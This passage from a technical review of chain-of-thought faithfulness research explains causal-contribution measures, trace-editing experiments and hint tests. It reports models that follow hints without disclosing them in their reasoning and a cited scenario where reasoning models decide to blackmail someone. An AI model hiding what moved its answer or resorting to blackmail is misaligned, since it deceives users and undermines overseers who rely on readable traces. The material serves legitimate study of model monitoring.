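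The contributions always add up to 1, so they describe only how the causes compare. Two causes get 0.5 each whether their probabilities are both 0.9 or both 0.1. The contributions also depend heavily on the circumstances. If the driver had been only slightly drunk and the storm had been rare and very severe, the drunkenness would have contributed almost nothing. We might therefore learn little about a trace's contribution on one prompt from its contribution on another.

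Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, also rejects degrees of contribution. Sartorio imagines cooking a bean dish with black beans and cilantro. The beans are a main ingredient, but any other beans would have done. There is much less cilantro, but nothing could replace it. The beans contributed more if what matters is how close a cause comes to being sufficient, and the cilantro contributed more if what matters is how close it comes to being necessary. Sartorio finds both standards equally plausible, sees no principled way to choose between them, and therefore concludes that the appearance of degrees is an illusion.

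A trace can contain both a long calculation that the network could have done internally and a single figure that it could only get by writing it down. The answer may depend much more on the single figure, even though the calculation takes up more of the trace.

Demirtas replies that conflicting standards don't usually make philosophers give up on a concept. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which actions are right, but hardly anyone concludes from this that moral rightness is an illusion. Theories of causation even conflict over whether something is a cause at all. This is a good answer to the claim that degrees don't exist, but it doesn't help someone who has to put a number on a trace, because it doesn't resolve the conflict between the standards.

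Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, agree with Sartorio and use their own paper as an example. They suppose that one author had the idea that made the paper possible but did almost no work, another put in the most hours, and another wrote most of the words. To say who contributed more, we have to say more of what, and they argue that "more causing" doesn't answer that. They accept that closeness to necessity, closeness to sufficiency and changes in probability are real and come in degrees. They recommend using whichever of these is relevant, without calling any of them the degree of causation.

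They also argue against combining the different quantities into one overall ranking. For this they borrow Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting that also applies to other rankings. Suppose we want a method that turns several rankings into one, and it should do four things:

- It should work for any set of rankings.
- It should put one item above another if every ranking does.
- It should compare two items without regard to how they stand to a third.
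- It should not simply copy one of the rankings every time.

When there are at least three items to rank, no method can do all four and always produce a complete, consistent ranking. Averaging numerical scores on a common scale avoids the theorem's limit, but it requires choosing how much weight each score gets. Anyone building a composite faithfulness score has to make the same choice.

Illari and colleagues agree that there is no unique measure, but say this doesn't matter. Their example is a person with diabetes whose blood glucose fell too low one morning. Dozens of things contributed, including the previous day's exercise, the insulin dose and breakfast, and listing them all wouldn't help prevent the next episode. Existing methods can estimate how much each factor changed the probability, timing and severity of the episode. The person can then decide which of those to act on.

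The two sides also interpret the psychological evidence differently. When experimenters ask people to rate causes on a scale, many choose points in the middle. Baron and colleagues suspect that these people are reporting how sure they are, citing a study by O'Neill and others. Participants in that study judged businesses that had dumped waste. Illari and colleagues point out that participants rated each business as less of a cause when more businesses had dumped waste, but were no less confident in their ratings. Some were completely sure that something was a weak cause. This is strong evidence that people distinguish the strength of a cause from their confidence, though it can't establish that causation itself has degrees.

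The two sides differ little in practice for anyone measuring traces, because both would have the researcher choose a quantity that suits the purpose and name it. Baron and colleagues also limit their objection to particular events. They find it plausible that causes differ in strength across a population, for example that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is. A finding that traces matter more for mathematics than for film reviews is also about a population, so their objection would not apply to it. Statements about a single patient, such as "this trace was 70% of the reason for the diagnosis", need the most care.

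### When the trace has a backup

A model may have several ways to reach the same answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the square root of 144, where a model might at once remember that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a method for calculating square roots, and match the question to similar ones from its training. They cite an experiment in which the model still answered 12 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted from the trace. They attribute such results partly to the "Hydra effect", in which one route takes over when another is blocked.

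Suppose that the trace would be enough to produce "yes", and so would a hidden route along the direct arrow from prompt to answer. Deleting the trace then changes nothing. But that result is compatible with three different accounts of what happened:

- Both routes ran and both fed into the answer. This is redundancy, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment and either would have killed.
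- The trace produced the answer, and the hidden route would have taken over only if the trace had been missing. This is pre-emption.
- The hidden route produced the answer, and the model would have used the trace only if the hidden route had failed. This is also pre-emption, with the trace as the backup.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate pre-emption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown.

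The table shows the result under each notion of degree, assuming that the trace describes its own route accurately, doesn't mention the hidden route, and contains only steps that the hidden route could replace.

| Notion of degree | Both routes ran | Trace ran, hidden route in reserve | Hidden route ran, trace in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the answer change if the trace is deleted? | No | No | No |
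| Fall in the answer probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of steps whose deletion matters | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Is the trace sufficient without the hidden route? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trace's degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 or 1/2 | 0 |
| Share of active routes disclosed | Half | All | None |
| Confidence that the trace did the work, from deletion alone | No basis for telling the cases apart | No basis for telling the cases apart | No basis for telling the cases apart |

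The middle case has two possible values because of a complication in Chockler and Halpern's definition. If their model includes only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy each get 1/2, as though the rocks had landed together. If the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Suzy's rises to 1, because the definition allows us to imagine that Suzy didn't throw while Billy's rock still missed, as it actually did. Chockler and Halpern admit that this is a strange thing to imagine when Billy never misses. If we rule it out, we have to suppose that Billy didn't throw. That counts as one change, so Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.

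An experimenter could try to produce the strange combination in a network by deleting the trace while holding the hidden route's internal activity at the level it had when the trace was present. If the answer then changed, it had depended on the trace. The experimenter would first have to find the hidden route, which is much harder than editing text.

Halpern stresses that any judgment about causes depends on the causal model used to describe the situation. A graph with only the prompt, the trace and the answer has no variable for whether the hidden route was active, so it can't distinguish the three cases. A researcher can at least check whether the trace would have been enough to produce the answer, by pairing it with a prompt that doesn't support that answer. This would distinguish a backup trace, which would still produce the answer, from a trace with no influence, which would not.

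A trace fails Barez and colleagues' condition of causal relevance in all three cases, including the one where it produced the answer and described how. This seems too harsh if a clinician wants to know why the model said "yes", since the trace in that case would be accurate. But the condition is the right standard for an overseer who hopes that a model can't do something dangerous without writing it down first. In all three cases the model could have reached the same answer without the trace, so the route it used this time doesn't matter for that purpose.

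## How much the answer changes when the trace is changed

Researchers usually test whether an answer causally depends on a trace by editing the trace and having the model answer again. The size of the change in the answer is the trace's counterfactual sensitivity, which depends heavily on the kind of edit.

### Six ways to edit a trace

In the perimeter problem, the model finds a hypotenuse of 13 cm and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. A researcher could edit that trace in at least six ways:

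- Cut it short. The researcher keeps only the first few steps, for example up to "the hypotenuse is 13", and asks for the answer at once.
- Insert a mistake. The researcher changes 13 to 14, and the model usually rewrites the rest of the trace from there before it answers.
- Paraphrase it. Another model rewords the trace and tries to keep its meaning. If the answer changes, the original wording may have carried information that a reader wouldn't notice.
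- Replace it with filler. Dots or other empty text take the place of the reasoning.
- Delete one step. The researcher removes a single sentence, keeps the rest and asks for the answer again, then does the same for each of the other sentences.
- Force a continuation. The researcher corrupts one step, removes everything after it, and makes the model carry on writing from there in the same response.

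Forcing a continuation is similar to inserting a mistake. The main difference is that some researchers who insert mistakes ask for the final answer in a new message, which gives the model another chance to work it out from the question.

### The original experiments

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first four edits as a set. The researchers mostly used a 175-billion-parameter model that was not a reasoning model in the current sense, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The model wrote 100 traces, averaging four sentences each, for every question in eight multiple-choice tests.

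The edits tested for three ways a trace can be unfaithful. Cutting the trace and adding mistakes tested for post-hoc reasoning, which is written after the answer is already inevitable. Filler tested whether the model benefited merely from having more tokens to compute with. Paraphrasing tested whether the wording contained a hidden code.

One question stated that 30% of the people in an invented country own a television, and that 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. Changing 24% to 20% in the trace clearly affected the answer. The model then got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

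Writing a trace changed fewer than 10% of answers on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% on algebra word problems. To combine the results from all the cutting points into one number, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the trace remained, and measured the area above the curve. That area is 0 if cutting never changes an answer. It was 0.02 for the easiest science questions and 0.44 for algebra. The area didn't closely follow how much a trace improved accuracy. A test of logical reasoning had the second-largest area, 0.26, even though writing a trace raised accuracy on it by only one percentage point.

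Filler did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing barely changed it, so the model seemed to be using the readable content of its traces. However, Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, cites later work in which meaningless filler preserved much of the benefit of a trace on some tasks. Wang argues that tests of a trace's content should therefore change the content but keep the amount of computation fixed. Many tests don't do this. For example, Zaman and Srivastava replace the entire trace with a single "..." because their earlier work found repeated filler less reliable. This replacement removes both the reasoning and nearly all the extra computation.

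Larger models also depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, dependence fell as models grew and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe the model's internal process, so they treated each experiment as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof of faithfulness. They also noted that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

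### Flips and changes in probability

The simplest score is whether the answer flipped. Zaman and Srivastava's filler test gives a trace 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, use a flip score alongside two graded ones. If *z* is the probability of the original answer with the original trace, and *z*′ is its probability after the edit, the three scores are:

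- drop in probability: Δ*p* = *z* − *z*′
- drop in log-probability: Δlog *p* = log *z* − log *z*′
- flip: 1 if a different answer is now the most likely, and 0 otherwise

The drop in log-probability measures relative change. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 both give 0.69 (using natural logarithms), because the probability halves each time. The plain drop is 0.45 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. It can never exceed *z*, so a model that was unsure to begin with can't get a high score on it.

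Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, wanted a score they could compare across models. Theirs, Normalized Logit Difference Decay (NLDD), uses logits, the token scores that go into softmax. They first calculate the correct answer's lead over its closest rival:

LD = (highest logit for the correct answer − highest logit for anything else) / *S*

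*S* is the standard deviation of the model's logits across its vocabulary, averaged over unedited traces. They then calculate how much of the lead disappears when they corrupt the trace:

NLDD = 100 × (LD with the clean trace − LD with the corrupted trace) / |LD with the clean trace|

*S* divides every term of the second formula, so it cancels out. The final division puts different models on the same scale. If the correct answer led at first, a score of 50 means its lead halved, 100 means the lead vanished, and anything higher means another answer overtook the correct one. Zero means the edit had no effect, and a negative score means damaging the trace increased the lead.

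The next table applies all these scores to the patient whose prompt includes the senior doctor's note. With trace B intact, the probability of "yes" is 0.90. For NLDD, we assume that "yes" is correct and "no" is the only other possible answer.

| Edit to trace B | Probability of "yes" | Δ*p* | Δlog *p* | NLDD | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 21 | No |
| Replaced with trace A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 118 | Yes |

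Both rows use the same model and the same trace, so the difference comes entirely from what replaces the trace. When trace B is blanked, the model still has the note and the test results, which are enough for "yes". Trace A gives it reasons to answer "no". Blanking tests whether the model needs trace B, while swapping tests whether other reasoning would change its answer, so a sensitivity score means little without a description of the edit.

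Graded scores can reveal effects that a count of flipped answers would miss. Ye and colleagues corrupted one step at a time and removed everything after it, using edits that kept the step's length similar and weren't too improbable under the model. On logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B had an average NLDD of 84, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had 21. Gemma 2 9B scored −52.5 while answering 99% of the puzzles correctly, so damaging its trace tended to make it more confident in the right answer. However, because the corrupted traces also lacked the later steps, NLDD mixes the effect of the error with the effect of losing those steps.

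Many companies don't give outsiders access to a model's probabilities, so researchers have to estimate them by sampling. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* does this for hints inserted into traces. For each of 50 queries, it counts how many of 100 responses with the hint and 100 without it contain an expected item. Sampling also suits cases where the model writes more reasoning after the edit, because the answer then depends on what it happens to write. But with 100 responses on each side, a fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is about one standard error, so sampling could easily miss the effect of blanking trace B.

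### Dependence rises with difficulty

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) used forced continuation to compare easy and hard questions. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the trace, and had the model continue. They sorted 21,238 continuations by whether the model silently ignored the error, openly corrected it or followed it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share that followed the error.

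| Dataset | Model's usual accuracy | Continuations that followed the error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is flawed because the maths edits changed a number or an operation, while the others inserted a false claim in words, such as a confident assertion of the wrong answer. Jia and Mu therefore tried both kinds of edit on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, one of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

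| Edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| False claim in words | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Errors spread more on the harder task whichever kind of edit Jia and Mu used, which supports their explanation. But the kind of edit also mattered a great deal on that task, making a difference of 46 percentage points. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, errors from numerical edits spread slightly less than errors from verbal ones, apparently because the numbers were irrelevant. Jia and Mu's statistical model attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of edit. This seems to understate the effect of the edit, because the model treats multistep arithmetic as a difficulty level of its own and so may attribute some of the effect of number edits there to difficulty.

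The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, which all had the same four-option format and the same kinds of edit. The share of errors that spread ranged from 7.5% in High School Psychology to 53.7% in Global Facts.

The 40.9% figure is probably too high. Two people labeled a sample of the continuations without seeing the automated labels. In the randomly chosen part of that sample, they found that 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations followed the error, compared with 44% under the automated labels. Their figures for MMLU and GSM8K were 15% and 0%, so the order of the datasets was the same.

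Scoring only the questions a model originally answered correctly can also bias the results. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) derives a formula for the bias. Let *A* be 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit, and *C* be 1 if the original answer was correct. The score on correctly answered questions minus the score on all questions equals Cov(*A*, *C*) / P(*C* = 1), where Cov is the covariance.

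Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and responds properly to the edit on 60 of those 80, but on only 5 of the other 20. Its score is 75% on the questions it got right and 65% on all 100. The formula gives the same ten-point gap, since the covariance is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.10. Pan and Pan measured a gap of 7.4 points on 1,000 arithmetic problems given to the model GLM-5.3. Jia and Mu had to discard a larger share of questions from their hardest dataset than from their easiest, so selection may explain part of the difference between the two datasets.

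The pattern mostly held for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which followed 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5% of the errors on the three datasets. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed far fewer: 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. Jia and Mu think its training taught it to check its own work. All three models are small by current standards, so these percentages may not apply to the largest ones.

Difficulty might matter because a model can sometimes recall an answer without reasoning. Resck and colleagues tested this by giving four small models the same questions in eight languages, since models can generally recall less in languages with little training text. One edit replaced a single word in the trace with its opposite. On knowledge questions, this changed the probability of 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The models relied on their traces for more answers in Yoruba, but did not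 rely on them more strongly for each answer.

The models produced usable responses to only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% of the English ones. But even among questions with usable responses in both languages, the edit changed Yoruba answers more often than English ones. On knowledge questions, it changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. On maths and logic questions, which a model has to work out in any language, the counts were much closer, at 73 and 40. Within each language, answers that a model was less confident about didn't depend on the trace any more than the others did, so low confidence can't fully explain the difference between the languages.

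### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, describe an eleven-step diagnosis that Claude Opus 4.6-R wrote for a 61-year-old man who had recently had a heart catheter. In one step the model notes a raised count of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, and in the last it concludes that he has cholesterol embolisation syndrome. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one step from the model's reasoning changed the answer less than 2% of the time, a pattern they call rigidity.

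One study tested 16 models on up to six tasks, using two main measures. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of steps that produce the original answer when the model sees only that step. The study multiplies necessity by (1 − sufficiency), so a trace scores highest when removing any step changes the answer and no single step is enough to produce it. It also combines necessity with the gain in accuracy from writing a trace to identify three modes.

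| Mode | Accuracy gain from the trace | Necessity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | Over 20 points | Over 20% | Nemotron-Ultra on school maths: 43 points, 89% |
| Scaffolding | Over 20 points | 20% or less | Kimi-K2.5 on school maths: 94 points, 1% |
| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | Claude Opus 4.6-R on film reviews: −5 points, 15% |

The low figure for medical questions is weaker evidence of decorative reasoning than it looks. If a researcher deletes the step about eosinophils, the model can still copy the diagnosis from step 11. Similarly, Lanham and colleagues avoided paraphrasing whole traces because their model nearly always stated its answer in the final steps. If the researcher deletes step 11 instead, the other ten steps still point to the same diagnosis. A trace this redundant can matter a lot as a whole even though no single step does. Kimi's maths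 results fit this description, and Basu and Chakraborty's scaffolding category at least allows for it.

Some of the high necessity scores look unreliable too. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6% on film reviews, where the only answers are "positive" and "negative". A model guessing at random would give the original answer about half the time, so 1.6% is far too low to reflect a lack of information. Most likely, many responses contained neither label and were counted as changes. Similarly, Kimi got 0% of film reviews right without a trace under three different prompts. Guessing would have got about half of them right, but Basu and Chakraborty conclude that Kimi can't do the task without reasoning. The medical result doesn't have this problem, because only a readable answer can count as unchanged.

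Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, projected a model's internal states onto its vocabulary to estimate when its answer had settled. When they replaced steps written after that point with text from elsewhere, accuracy changed by only 0.002. This is good evidence that some late steps add little, although accuracy can also stay nearly the same when some answers change from right to wrong and a similar number change from wrong to right.

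### Editing a checklist

When someone edits reasoning written in ordinary prose, it is hard to know how the answer should change. *Breaking the Chain* avoids this by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate working into a decision. In one, a model marks a chemistry answer by filling in a list of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points. If an experimenter flips an item, adding up the points again gives the correct new mark.

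The paper tests 12 models on four such tasks and calculates two scores. The first is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches its working before any edit. The second is the share in which its decision matches the working both before and after an edit. On three of the four tasks, the second score was roughly 20 percentage points lower on average.

Some of that gap would appear even if a model depended entirely on its stated reasoning. Suppose it always tries to add up the points but succeeds only 80% of the time, with independent errors. It would score 80% before the edit but succeed both before and after it only 64% of the time, a gap of 16 points. In line with this, the gap largely disappeared when models passed the checklist to an external tool that applied the rule for them.

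But unreliable arithmetic can't explain the largest gaps. When the largest Qwen3 model predicted the output of short programs, its answers matched its own working in 74% of cases before the edit, but matched the edited working in only 17%. The model could work out the output directly from the program, so it didn't need the edited steps. On the chemistry task, where models did poorly without applying the marking scheme, the strongest models had gaps of only 6 to 13 points.

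Models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. That is worrying for a doctor who fixes an item on a model's checklist and expects the diagnosis to change. But the corrections came from cases where the model's working was wrong to begin with, and these were probably harder, which may explain part of the difference.

### Edits that the model would never have written

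An edited trace may change a model's answer because the text is strange, whatever its content. The model might ignore a sentence that doesn't fit, which would make the trace seem less important than it is. The odd text might also disrupt its answer, which would make the trace seem more important than it is.

Even edits meant to be harmless can change a model's answer or lower its accuracy. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that paraphrasing removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and lowered accuracy. In Resck and colleagues' work, paraphrasing changed answers twice as often as inserting mistakes did.

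*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sentence added to a trace has more effect when the model generates it at that point than when it comes from elsewhere. In the test scenario, reasoning models sometimes decide to blackmail someone. The researchers first inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, which were handwritten or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context. These had almost no effect. The researchers then used resampling: they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. These had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail completely. Handwritten edits can therefore seriously understate a trace's influence. However, resampling can't test a sentence the model would almost never write.

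Resampling also reveals that models often write a deleted idea again later in the trace. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's importance by comparing the answers when the sentence is present with those when its meaning is absent from the entire remainder:

importance = D(answers when the idea never reappears ‖ answers when the sentence is present)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Sentences about the model's survival, which a reader might easily take for the motive, had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, less than that of sentences that planned the blackmail.

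Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid inserting any text at all. They stop a trace just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They do the same just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

advantage = P(original answer | trace up to and including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

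In one geometry problem, a step that found a sign error raised this probability from about 52% to 94%. An earlier step that also considered whether there was a mistake didn't change it. Steps that moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points were fairly rare. Nearly every response to the hardest competition problems contained at least one, but a smaller share of responses to easier problems did. This supports Jia and Mu's finding about difficulty without relying on artificial errors.

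But advantage compares a step only with what the model would otherwise have written. If the model always calculates the hypotenuse next, that step has an advantage of zero, even if the model couldn't find the perimeter without it. So a low score can mean either that the step was useless or that it was predictable.

Unnatural edits are still useful for directly testing how a model responds to text it didn't write. Jia and Mu point out that deployed models increasingly have to continue from such text, which can include search results, the output of other programs or a malicious insertion.

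### When ignoring an edit is good reasoning

If a trace contains a false step and the model still gives the right answer, we can't tell from the answer alone whether the model ignored the trace or read it and caught the mistake.

von Recum and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with seven kinds of edit, including wrong steps, invented mathematical facts and passages from Wikipedia. On maths problems that all the models could solve, most models nearly always recovered. They often did so after writing something like "let me check", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the trace. The models had plainly responded to the inserted text, but a score based only on the final answer would be close to zero. The paper counts recovery as robustness, while a standard test of dependence would count the same behaviour as unfaithfulness.

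Jia and Mu's three categories are meant to separate open correction from silent disregard, but the two are hard to tell apart. They used a language model to label the continuations that didn't end in a wrong answer, and the share labelled as silent disregard ranged from 4% to 89% depending on its instructions. The share that followed the error didn't depend on those instructions, so they rely on it most.

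In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) insert a flawed argument at the start of the model's reasoning and count the output as faithful only if it meets two conditions. First, the output must be consistent, so if it departs from an earlier conclusion, it must openly identify what was wrong. Second, the inserted argument must change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer. Across 12 models and 7,186 items, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly because they were inconsistent.

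This only partly answers the objection. A model that explains the flaw and returns to its original conclusion passes the first check but fails the second if neither conclusion has changed, so a competent correction can still count as unfaithful.

One way to avoid this problem is to swap in reasoning that contains no mistake. Trace A is a reasonable reading of the same test results as trace B, so if a model still answers "yes" after the swap, it can't be because it caught an error.

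### Training a model to depend on its trace

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, train models to change their answers when someone breaks their reasoning. During training, an editing program makes a small change to the trace, such as turning a plus into a minus. The model then gets a lower loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, if its answer probabilities move further from what they were:

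total loss = ordinary loss − λ × D(answers with the original trace ‖ answers with the broken trace)

The ordinary loss rewards the correct answer, and λ sets the weight of the second term. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the heart-disease example, D would be about 0.01 for blanking trace B and 0.55 for replacing it with trace A, so a change like the replacement would be rewarded much more.

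On school maths, a model with ordinary training changed 22.4% of its correct answers when the trace was broken. The new method raised this to 85.1%, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. In an example from the paper, the broken trace contains "20 + 8 = 12". The ordinary model still answers 12, but the newly trained one answers 28.

A model might learn to recognise damaged traces and change its answer only then. Akter and colleagues found that training with a fixed set of swaps was vulnerable to such shortcuts, so they used a second model to propose more varied edits. The trained models still changed 64% to 76% of their answers after kinds of edit that were absent from training. This makes the simplest shortcuts unlikely, but all of these tests still use damaged traces, so they don't establish that the model depends on an intact trace to the same extent.

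If the added dependence is real, it could be valuable, because the model would be less able to bypass what it wrote. But a model that answers 28 is following the corrupted trace when the right answer is 12, which von Recum and colleagues would count as a failure to recover. The training also rewards a change in the answer without checking whether the trace includes everything that influenced the answer. A diagnostic model could become highly sensitive to edits of trace B and still leave the senior doctor's note out of its trace.

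## Whether the trace names what moved the answer

To find out what a trace leaves out, a researcher has to know beforehand what it should include. The simplest way to know this is to add an influence to the prompt.

### The hint test

A hint test adds a cue to a question and checks whether the trace acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* ran one on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. It had four steps:

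1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random, add a hint that points to it, and ask again.
3. Keep the case if the model switches to the hinted option, and drop it otherwise.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The score is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = kept cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint / all kept cases

If a hint changes 40 of 100 answers and the model acknowledges using it in 10 of those 40 traces, the disclosure rate is 25%. A passing mention doesn't count as acknowledgment, because a model might reach its answer some other way and only then compare it with the hint. Another language model reads each trace and judges whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

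In the example of the senior doctor's note, the probability of "yes" is 0.20 without the note and 0.90 with it, so the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes" and the case counts. Trace B fails because it never mentions the senior doctor. It gets no credit for the reasons it does give, although they also affect the answer. If the model had added "the senior doctor's suspicion tips the balance", the trace would have passed, even if every probability had stayed the same. If the note had raised the probability of "yes" for another patient from 0.10 to 0.45, that case would not have counted, because the answer would still have been "no".

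### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As *Lie to Me* recounts, they added biasing cues to prompts, such as an answer from a supposed expert, and the models followed the cues without mentioning them. Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint moved the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in the question but used them in their answers.

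*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates. The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, though a second way of judging the same traces gave 82.6%. Individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Disclosure also varied greatly with the kind of hint.

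| What the hint told the model | Answers it moved | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

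Some of these switches may be accidents, since any change to a prompt can alter an answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. A sixth cue, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches, which suggests how many might be accidental. If 186 of the 650 switches in the top row were also accidents, and none of those traces mentioned the hint, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50%, still the lowest in the table. Accidents therefore probably don't explain the whole difference.

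The professor's opinion most resembles the senior doctor's note, and just under half of the traces that followed it did not disclose it. But all these hints pointed to wrong answers, while a senior doctor is usually right. *Lie to Me* cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this difference holds for other models and tasks, tests with misleading hints will overstate how often traces disclose good advice.

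DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in the newer one. The newer test used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated the model between the tests. A disclosure rate describes how a model responds to particular hints under a particular scoring rule, so the difference between the two scores doesn't establish progress.

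Many users see only the model's final reply, which mentions the hint much less often than the trace does. A keyword search, cruder than the main test, found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. *Lie to Me* interprets this gap as suppression. That may be right, but a final reply normally leaves out most of the reasoning, so omitting the hint doesn't by itself indicate concealment. Either way, a clinician who reads only the reply usually won't learn about the hint.

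### Correlating mentions with effects

A model could pass every hint test by copying the whole prompt into its trace, which would then mention every hint along with everything that didn't matter. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *The Probabilities Also Matter* about an earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues. That test inserts a word into a question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the word. Siegel and colleagues also object to counting only changed answers, because the test then treats a word as important if it moves a probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%.

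Their solution is to insert many different words and ask whether explanations mention the influential ones more often than the others. They measure a word's influence by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after the insertion, *P* and *Q*:

shift = ½ × Σ |*P*(answer) − *Q*(answer)|

The sum covers all possible answers. With only "yes" and "no", the shift is the change in the probability of "yes", so the senior doctor's note has a shift of 0.70. The score is the correlation between the shift and the mention, where a mention counts as 1 and an omission as 0. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that mentions don't help predict influence.

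Suppose a researcher adds four different lines, one at a time, to the heart patient's prompt. The probability of "yes" starts at 0.20 each time.

| Added line | New probability of "yes" | Shift | Answer changes? | Mentioned in the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senior doctor suspects yes | 0.90 | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| His brother had a heart attack at 45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | Yes |
| He smokes | 0.45 | 0.25 | No | Yes |
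| He came by bus | 0.25 | 0.05 | No | No |

Two lines changed the answer and the traces mentioned one of them, so a yes-or-no test gives 50%. The average shift is 0.35 and the average mention is 0.5. Multiplying each line's differences from these two averages and summing the products gives −0.05. The squared differences add up to 0.225 for the shifts and 1 for the mentions. The correlation is therefore −0.05 / √(0.225 × 1), or about −0.11, which makes mentions almost useless here as a guide to what mattered.

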